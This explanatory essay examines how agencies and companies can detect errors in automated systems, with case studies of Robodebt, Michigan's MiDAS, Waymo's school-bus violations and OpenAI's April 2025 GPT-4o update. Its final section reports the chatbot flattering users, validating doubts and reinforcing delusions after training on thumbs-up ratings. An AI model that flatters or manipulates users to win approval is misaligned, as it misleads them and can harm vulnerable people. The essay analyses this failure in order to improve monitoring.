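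The inquiry, a Royal Commission that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had misled both the Cabinet and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The commission also knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. The government had expected to save A$4.8 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, it saved about A$406 million and spent A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

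### Five years of warnings

Officials had evidence that averaging was inaccurate before they launched the scheme. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, also had legal advice against it. The summary of the inquiry gives this sequence:

| Date | Evidence | Who had it | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | More than 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand | Human Services | Kept developing the scheme |
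| 2014 | Legal advice that averaging might not comply with the law | Social Services | Objected, after which Human Services left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of the people in the trial did not respond | Human Services | Drafted a briefing for the department's head, then withheld it |
| 2016 | Warnings from a compliance officer | Human Services managers | Carried on |
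| 2016–2017 | Tribunal rulings against averaged debts | Human Services lawyers | Neither appealed nor stopped averaging |
| August 2018 | Draft advice from an outside law firm | Social Services | Left it in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General's opinion that averaging was unlawful | Human Services, by then renamed Services Australia | Told the minister five weeks later |

The 95% figure would include differences of only a few dollars, so it should have prompted a closer look at how large the differences were. Obtaining it took only some staff time. The trial result was also alarming because people who did not respond got a debt calculated from averages. The inquiry therefore concluded that about 60% of cases in the full scheme would produce debts that were probably wrong.

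The delay came almost entirely from the last step, acting on the evidence, so faster labels would not have helped. Ministers wanted the savings, and officials were afraid to deliver bad news. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the four other people it investigated.

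The department also used a poor measure of accuracy, the share of letters that ended in a debt. About 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 did, and critics described the other 20% as the error rate. Neither number measured errors. Someone who never opened the letter could end up with a debt by default, and each of those debts made the system look more accurate.

### The tribunal rulings

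Australians can challenge a benefit debt before a tribunal, which at the time was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2016 its members set aside several debts calculated from averaged income. On 8 March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that a yearly average could not prove that a debt existed. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

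Human Services did not appeal. It treated the ruling as settling only one person's case and kept averaging everyone else's income. Carney made four more such rulings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other people with similar debts could not cite them. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have brought the issue into the open.

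The department argued in its defence that tribunal members did not all agree with Carney. An agency doesn't have to change a national programme whenever one member rules against it, but if it thinks the ruling is wrong, it can appeal and get an answer that settles the question. The Federal Court later said the government could have avoided the hardship by following the rulings or appealing against them.

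The official in charge of appeals told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The department had already compiled a list of the Robodebt rulings, which the same official sent to the chief lawyer in April 2017. An updated list in May included the March ruling and noted no grounds for appeal. The department had the information it needed, but no rule required anyone to stop the scheme because of it.

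The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that most still had no agency-wide way of learning from tribunal rulings. It also noted that in October 2024, Social Services said it would review another group of debts using its own reading of the law, even though a tribunal decision in August had cast doubt on its method.

### What appeals can measure

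Suppose an agency accuses 10,000 people, 200 appeal and 100 win. The 50% success rate among appeals is little evidence about the 9,800 people who didn't appeal. The agency's mistakes could number anywhere from 100 (1%), if all of those people were guilty, to 9,900 (99%), if all of them were innocent. This is a form of the selective labels problem in lending, except that here a label exists only if the accused person appeals.

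To narrow the range, the agency has to know who appeals. If tribunals decide correctly,

odds of error among all accusations = odds of winning an appeal ÷ R,

where R is how many times more likely a wrongly accused person is to appeal than a rightly accused one. In the example the odds of winning are 1 to 1:

| Wrongly accused people appeal | R | True error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five times as often as the others | 5 | 17% |
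| As often as the others | 1 | 50% |
| Half as often as the others | 0.5 | 67% |

Innocent people do not necessarily appeal more often than guilty people, because they may be less likely to expect a letter or may have moved since claiming benefits.

Michigan is a rare case in which R can be estimated, because the agency later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases from the period. If 92% of those appeals succeeded, in line with the auditor's figure, about 48,700 of the roughly 67,700 fraud findings (72%) were wrong. About 9% of the wrong findings had gone through an appeal, compared with 2% of the others, so R was about 4.5. The success rate of appeals therefore overstated the error rate, but it correctly showed that the system was failing badly. Appeals left more than 90% of the wrong findings in place.

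A random review gives a much better estimate for about the same work. If reviewers check 300 decisions and find that 30% are wrong, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/300) = 0.052,

or about 5 points either way. Appeals are still useful because claimants may bring evidence that a reviewer wouldn't think to ask for, and because a tribunal can rule on whether the method is legal. They are also slow. In 2023–24, tribunal cases against Services Australia took a median of 16 weeks from application to resolution.

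### Review before collection

A better design starts with a review of randomly chosen accusations before the agency takes any money. A small sample is enough to reveal a very high error rate. Suppose the agency will tolerate an error rate of 10%, and staff check ten accusations by hand. They would find four or more errors only about 1% of the time if the true rate were 10%, but almost every time at MiDAS's rate of 85%. Such a check could have led the agency to stop MiDAS before it sent the first letter, provided that the reviewers contacted employers and claimants instead of rereading the computer's data.

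If a system passes this first test, the agency could delay collection until staff have reviewed 300 cases. At a tolerated error rate of 10%, it would expect 30 errors, and 46 would be three standard deviations above that. A system with a 30% error rate would produce about 90. After this review, the agency could use a smaller weekly sample and a CUSUM chart to detect later changes in the error rate.

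The agency should also track reversals separately for each type of decision. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that reached them, far below the 92% for fraud findings. The two figures cover different periods, but they show how an overall average can hide the worst category. The Ombudsman recommends that Australian agencies report both reversal rates and settlements to senior staff every quarter. Otherwise, an agency can keep its reversal rate low by settling whenever it expects to lose. If an agency cancels a debt after an appeal begins, it should count that as a reversal.

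The last part is a rule, fixed in advance, that pauses the system. For example, if people normally win 20% of appeals against a type of decision, the agency could stop collecting when they win ten of the latest 20. Chance alone would produce that about once in 390 groups of 20, so an agency that checked 20 types of decision every month would get a false alarm about every year and a half. After pausing, the agency should review a random sample of those decisions, because the appeals can't show how many others are wrong. If a single ruling finds the method itself unlawful, the agency should either appeal or stop using it.

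Someone outside the agency should decide when to restart a paused system. Human Services paused Robodebt in January 2017, after heavy press criticism. The department resumed it after the Ombudsman, whom officials had misled, concluded that the system was operating lawfully. Nobody had set a maximum error rate for the restart.

Australian agencies still pause systems without such a test. Brookes (2026), in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, reports that the government was about to resume automated welfare penalties. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to follow policy. Advocates said the government had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions. A month later, the Treasurer confirmed a pause in letters telling employers that they owed pension contributions, after news reports compared the letters to Robodebt. The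 tax office responded by citing the A$2.2 billion it had collected, according to Tse (2026), in *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*. As with Robodebt's savings, that figure doesn't show how many of the demands were right.

The Royal Commission recommended an independent body to audit automated decisions, and a ban on collecting a debt while someone disputes it. The ban would help people who object, but in Michigan most of the wrongly accused never appealed. Only a review that includes people who haven't complained would protect them.

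### Cost and real fraud

Agencies automate to save staff time, and manual review uses up some of the time saved. Reviewing only a sample keeps that amount small. At three hours a case, 300 reviews take 900 hours, about half a year's work for one person. Robodebt's savings depended on removing staff from the process, but the department ended up hiring large numbers of temporary workers to answer questions from the people it had accused.

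The more serious objection is that reviews and pauses give real fraudsters time to take the money and disappear. The Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims* reports that Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic and had switched off one of its fraud detection tools for a time. A rule that stopped all fraud checks whenever appeals went badly could be very expensive.

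The pause therefore has to apply to automatic accusations and collection, while the computer continues to flag suspicious claims for staff. Whether a delay of a few weeks matters depends on the type of case. Robodebt pursued money that people had received up to five years earlier, so waiting for a review would have made almost no difference. A criminal who claims benefits under a stolen identity may be gone in days, so in those cases the agency needs to hold the payment and ask for proof of identity before releasing it.

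Holding payments can hurt honest people too. In December 2022, Michigan had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had paid nothing in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but any honest claimants among them had still not been paid. A hold should have a deadline, and the random review should include held claims as well as accusations.

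## Driverless taxis and rare accidents

A benefits agency can estimate its error rate by re-examining 300 files, but fatal crashes are so rare that the operator of a driverless taxi service has too few cases to estimate its death rate. Even human drivers in America cover about 80 million miles for each person killed. Faster reporting would not help, because the operator already learns of a fatal crash within hours.

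### Miles without a death

The calculation used for the chest X-ray audits also applies to miles driven. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving N miles without a death is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/N. So after N miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N.

The American rate is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs about 250 million miles without a death to show that its own rate is no higher. Each death raises the requirement:

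| Deaths so far | Miles needed to match the human rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death.

The operator also needs a rule for which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a crash in Dallas in which a car hit a man, who then hit a Waymo, one of Alphabet's driverless taxis, in the opposite lane. A rule that includes every fatal crash involving a Waymo would count this death, but a rule limited to crashes the Waymo caused probably would not. The operator has to choose the rule in advance, because the first death adds 145 million miles to the requirement.

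Software updates make the problem harder, since miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence of a new version's safety. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, a version in use for eight weeks would cover 16 million miles. If nobody died, the upper bound on its death rate would still be 19 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate.

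Waymo pools the miles from all versions of its driving system. It justifies this by arguing that recent miles make up most of the total and that studies of automatic braking also combine different products. It relies on tests before each release to judge new software. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's past safety, but it can hide a bad version. If the injury crash rate doubled during 16 million of Waymo's 271 million miles, the overall rate would rise by only 6%.

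### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from its published percentages.

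| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

The human figures come from police reports and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts its own crashes regardless of fault. Its researchers described the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the total was 56.7 million miles.

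Police never hear about some injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with that adjustment and 74% fewer without it. The human drivers also include drunk drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little, since an insurance study that Waymo cites found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent models and 92% fewer than for all cars. Waymo can't compare its cars with sober drivers alone because it has no mileage data for them.

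The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, made its own estimate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers judged which reported crashes were serious enough that a human driver would probably have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate. This supports the direction of Waymo's result, though it covers fewer miles and less severe crashes.

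*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. One clear gap is freeway driving, which Waymo leaves out because it has driven too few miles there. Yet *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo also publishes no separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven enough miles for one.

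### Counting commoner events

An operator can detect a change much sooner by counting events that happen more often. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so it averaged roughly 3.3 million miles a week over the following year. By the 9p/d² rule, it would need these distances to detect a doubling:

| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths, at the human rate | 0.012 | 750 million | 4.4 years |
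| Waymo crashes with serious injury or death | 0.011 | 810 million | 4.7 years |
| Waymo crashes with an airbag deployment | 0.29 | 31 million | 9 weeks |
| Waymo crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 13 million | 4 weeks |

Near misses and hard braking can reveal a change even sooner. If a fleet's cars brake hard once every 1,000 miles, the operator needs only 9,000 miles of driving to detect a doubling of that rate, and Waymo's fleet would drive that far in under half an hour.

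These events are useful proxies only if they become more frequent as the risk of death rises, and hard braking may not. A car that brakes late for pedestrians will brake hard more often, but a car that fails to detect them won't brake at all, so its record may look better as it becomes more dangerous. An operator can also tune its software to brake more gently, which lowers the count without making anyone safer.

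The ratio between the proxy and the serious harm also has to stay about the same. Waymo's own data show that the ratio for its cars differs from the ratio for human drivers. If serious crashes had fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes, Waymo would have had about ten instead of three. This may be partly because nearly half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with a sixth for human drivers, and such collisions are rarely fatal at city speeds. The count of three could rise, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it doesn't yet have a police report.

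Here the proxy overstated the risk, but a software update could make it understate the risk. If the update prevented many minor collisions but introduced one rare, deadly fault, the injury rate would fall while the risk of death rose. An operator therefore needs to count several kinds of event separately, including dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused a crash.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop arm and flashes its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta.

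Waymo explained one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid delaying buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, but the software misclassified them as blocking it, and they drove on while the stop arm was still out.

The Austin school district's 519 buses all had cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally, and these recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district mailed a ticket for each violation to Waymo, the registered owner. But nobody at the district noticed the pattern until a television station broadcast video of a similar case in Atlanta in September. That case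 led the district to review its footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Its bus drivers had not reported any of the violations. The Atlanta video also prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

Waymo's own monitoring of cars on the road also picked up an incident on 22 September, which the company later identified as the first known case of this fault. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The outside cameras had recorded violations a month before Waymo's first known case, and they gave the public and the regulator evidence that didn't depend on Waymo.

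The cameras' independence also matters because a car's own log records the output of its software. If the software wrongly determines that the car may pass a bus, a monitor that relies on the same software may record a correct decision. A camera on the bus shows that the stop arm was out even when the car's software makes that error.

The district could have found the problem sooner by sorting its tickets by registered owner each week. Thousands of drivers pass its buses every year, so 19 cases are easy to miss in the total, but several tickets for one company within a month would have stood out.

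Waymo releases software to its fleet in stages, and the faulty version reached most cars only in mid-September. A staged rollout can easily miss events this rare. Austin's cameras recorded about 1.5 violations a week. If a tenth of the cars had run the new software for four weeks with the same rate of violations per car, the cameras would have recorded 0.6 violations on average, with a 55% chance of recording none.

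### Violations after the fix

Waymo installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the district complained of five violations since 5 November (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Some of those cars may still have been running the old version. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when its buses were busiest, and Waymo refused. On 24 November NHTSA wrote to ask Waymo whether it would file a recall (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

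In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. Violations continued, and the district's total reached 24 by mid-January. The cameras recorded five violations in the roughly six school weeks after the fix, compared with about nine expected at the earlier rate. If the rate had not changed, a count that low would still occur about one time in ten, so two months of tickets were not enough to tell whether violations had become rarer.

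One of the January cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No change to the August software's predictions would have prevented this. Waymo had also linked only 12 tickets to the original fault, leaving at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations unexplained by it.

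Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This may be true, since five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, and drivers in Austin pass stopped school buses about 7,000 times a year. But checking the claim requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each met, which the published reports don't give. Even if the claim is true, the software could still have a defect. Unlike one driver's carelessness, which a ticket may correct, a defect affects every car that runs the software.

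On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. This confirms that the problem continued but doesn't show that it got worse, because the period after the fix was longer and Waymo's fleet had grown. Waymo says it has had no tickets for school bus violations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

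Counting encounters with stopped buses would make that claim testable. If Waymo's cars had 3,000 encounters without a violation, the 3/N rule would give 95% confidence that they now pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000.

### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For driverless vehicles, the deadlines are:

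| What happened in the crash | When the report is due |
| --- | --- |
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days of learning of it |
| Other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the driverless vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month |
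| Less damage, if another vehicle hit the driverless one | No report |

The 2025 amendment extended the one-day deadline to five days and dropped a separate ten-day report, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. The Federal Register lists the other changes, including the damage threshold and an end to monthly reports from companies with no crashes. When one of Waymo's cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, the last day allowed.

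Four extra days hardly affect the detection of a gradual change, since Waymo needs about nine weeks to detect even a doubling of airbag deployments. They matter more when a single crash reveals a fault that could injure someone else the same week. Because of the damage threshold, companies no longer report some minor crashes, so the total number of reported crashes could fall in June 2025 even if the cars were driving just as before.

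The order has larger gaps. It defines a crash as a physical impact, so it doesn't cover near misses or the school-bus violations. NHTSA can still investigate such behaviour, but it has to learn of it some other way, and it learned of the school-bus violations from a television report. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive. The IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the software version confidential, which can prevent outsiders from tracing a rise in crashes to an update.

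NHTSA could close much of this gap by asking for miles driven and traffic tickets, broken down by software version. Ticket counts would be hard to compare between cities, because a city without cameras on its buses would record few violations no matter how the cars behaved. NHTSA would have to compare each city with its own past, or count tickets only in places where the cameras are already running.

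## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

No instrument records whether a chatbot's reply helped its user. OpenAI judged ChatGPT partly by signs that users liked its replies, such as thumbs-up ratings and return visits. In April 2025 it released an update that did well on both measures, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

### Five days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT praised whatever they wrote. When one user mockingly proposed a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation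 based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night its staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to detect the problem and about five to remove the update.

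Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the user hasn't earned. OpenAI said that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The rollback removed only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A company that compares each version only with the previous one can easily miss a fault that both share.

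### How ratings entered the training

In the last stage of ChatGPT's training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply.

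OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
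| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once the thumbs ratings count for more than a third of the total, training favours the flattering reply, even though neither signal's score for either reply has changed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It had tested the changes one by one, and each had looked beneficial.

Thumbs ratings are a proxy for whether a reply helped, and data from a rival chatbot show where the proxy fails. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, using an automated classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted on Claude's words or moral judgements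 in ways that went against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings can therefore pick up harm that the user notices, but a person who has come to believe something false is likely to be pleased with the conversation.

The evidence is limited because people choose whether to rate replies, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer and scores replies during training. Its scores neither clearly favored nor clearly penalized the worrying replies. Training on human preferences neither makes flattery inevitable nor prevents it.

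### Why the tests looked good

Before release, OpenAI tested the update offline on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, general usefulness and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but the test can only detect differences in what the company measures. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the replies of the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily.

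An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version and it harms 70 of them. If all 70 switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points, which no one would notice. If the 70 were enjoying the conversations, approval wouldn't fall at all.

Short tests can also mislead, though experts don't think they usually do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, and the specialists thought it rare for a change that looks good early to turn out bad later. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

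The exceptions included changes to content quality, the kind of change most like flattery. Facebook once weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. If flattery works the same way, people will tire of it and a longer A/B test will reveal the fault. But a longer test that still counts only visits will miss the users who come to depend on a chatbot, because they keep coming back.

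OpenAI had one warning before the launch. Its Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said that it felt off, too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user. OpenAI says that sycophancy was not explicitly part of the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Managers chose to go with good test results over these impressions, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

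That is easier to see in hindsight, and a company that cancelled every release because a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But managers could have used the unease to decide what to measure next. Testers could have written 100 prompts that each proposed a bad idea and given them to both versions. If the old version had endorsed 20 of the ideas and HH had endorsed 40, the gap would have been more than three standard errors. The test might have taken a day or two.

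### The harm that users did not report

The people who complained in April may not have been the people in danger. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users described the flattery as irritating rather than harmful. They thought that isolated people and people with mental health problems were at the highest risk of becoming dependent on it. People who believe the praise have no reason to complain, so early complaints tend to come from those who find it absurd.

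OpenAI had an early signal of this slower harm too. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They were not yet searching for psychological distress, so OpenAI had no count of such conversations that could have shown an increase.

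The harm became public through families and reporters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that spring sued OpenAI, arguing it was responsible for his death. That week, the Wall Street Journal reported on a man who had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. By November, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine had gone to hospital and three had died.

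Cases found this way can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without ChatGPT. The April update also can't have caused all of them, since the Californian boy had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. Withdrawing HH ended the most obvious flattery but did not address conversations that had gone wrong under earlier versions.

Tracing a death to a chatbot can take months because the evidence is on the dead person's devices. In one of the newest lawsuits, a father in Lebanon alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son into dark philosophical discussions and romanticised death. The boy died in April 2026. His family says it had no information for three months while the police examined his devices, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If relatives never look at the conversations,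 perhaps nobody will connect the death to the chatbot.

That case is one of 33 lawsuits that a California court is handling together. State governments have also sued, starting with Florida in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits that eight more attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to build dependence.

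These are allegations, and OpenAI contests the cases. It told the states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more, but that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement on the families' lawsuits because first filings often leave out many of the circumstances. The company also argues in court that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from the stricter rules of product liability. It has since retired GPT-4o, which by then was the subject of eight lawsuits, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*.

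### Estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, six months after the update, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column is calculated from the about 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
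| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap because one person can show several of these signs. OpenAI produced the figures by writing detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, having outside clinicians review the definitions, and searching a sample of real conversations for matches.

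Searching for something so rare produces many false alarms. If the search wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, or 0.05%, those users would make up about five-sevenths of the 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't give the rate in its post. The search also misses people who never mention their state of mind. Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

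Even accurate figures would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Among 800 million users, some will be psychotic or suicidal in any week whatever software they use, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would need to know what the rate would have been if people had not used ChatGPT or had used a different version.

Population surveys make a poor baseline. They may cover the past year instead of one week, and survey answers differ from remarks in a chat. People who use ChatGPT may also differ from the general population in age, health and loneliness.

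It would be better to run the same search on stored conversations from before the flattering updates. That would keep the definitions constant, but the users also changed, growing from about 500 million a week in April to 800 million by the autumn. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with Claude. Worrying conversations became more common in their data during 2025, but they could not tell whether the model had changed, different people were giving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide. Only randomly assigning users to different versions would separate these explanations.

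### Tests for flattery and emotional reliance

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let bad behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results were good. In October 2025 it also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

On the new test for emotional reliance, the latest version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the test from cases its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. OpenAI estimated that unacceptable replies in real conversations on sensitive topics had fallen by 65% to 80%.

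The clinicians, who judged replies to difficult conversations, found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o. Their judgement is better evidence than the automated tests, because OpenAI had trained the model to follow much the same definitions that those tests used to mark it. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Like the automated tests, they assessed only what the model wrote, so none of this testing measured whether users got better or worse.

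### Safety notes across conversations

A test of single replies also misses danger that builds up slowly. A question that is harmless from most people may be alarming from someone who described a crisis the day before. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and the model might have no access to what a user had written in an earlier one.

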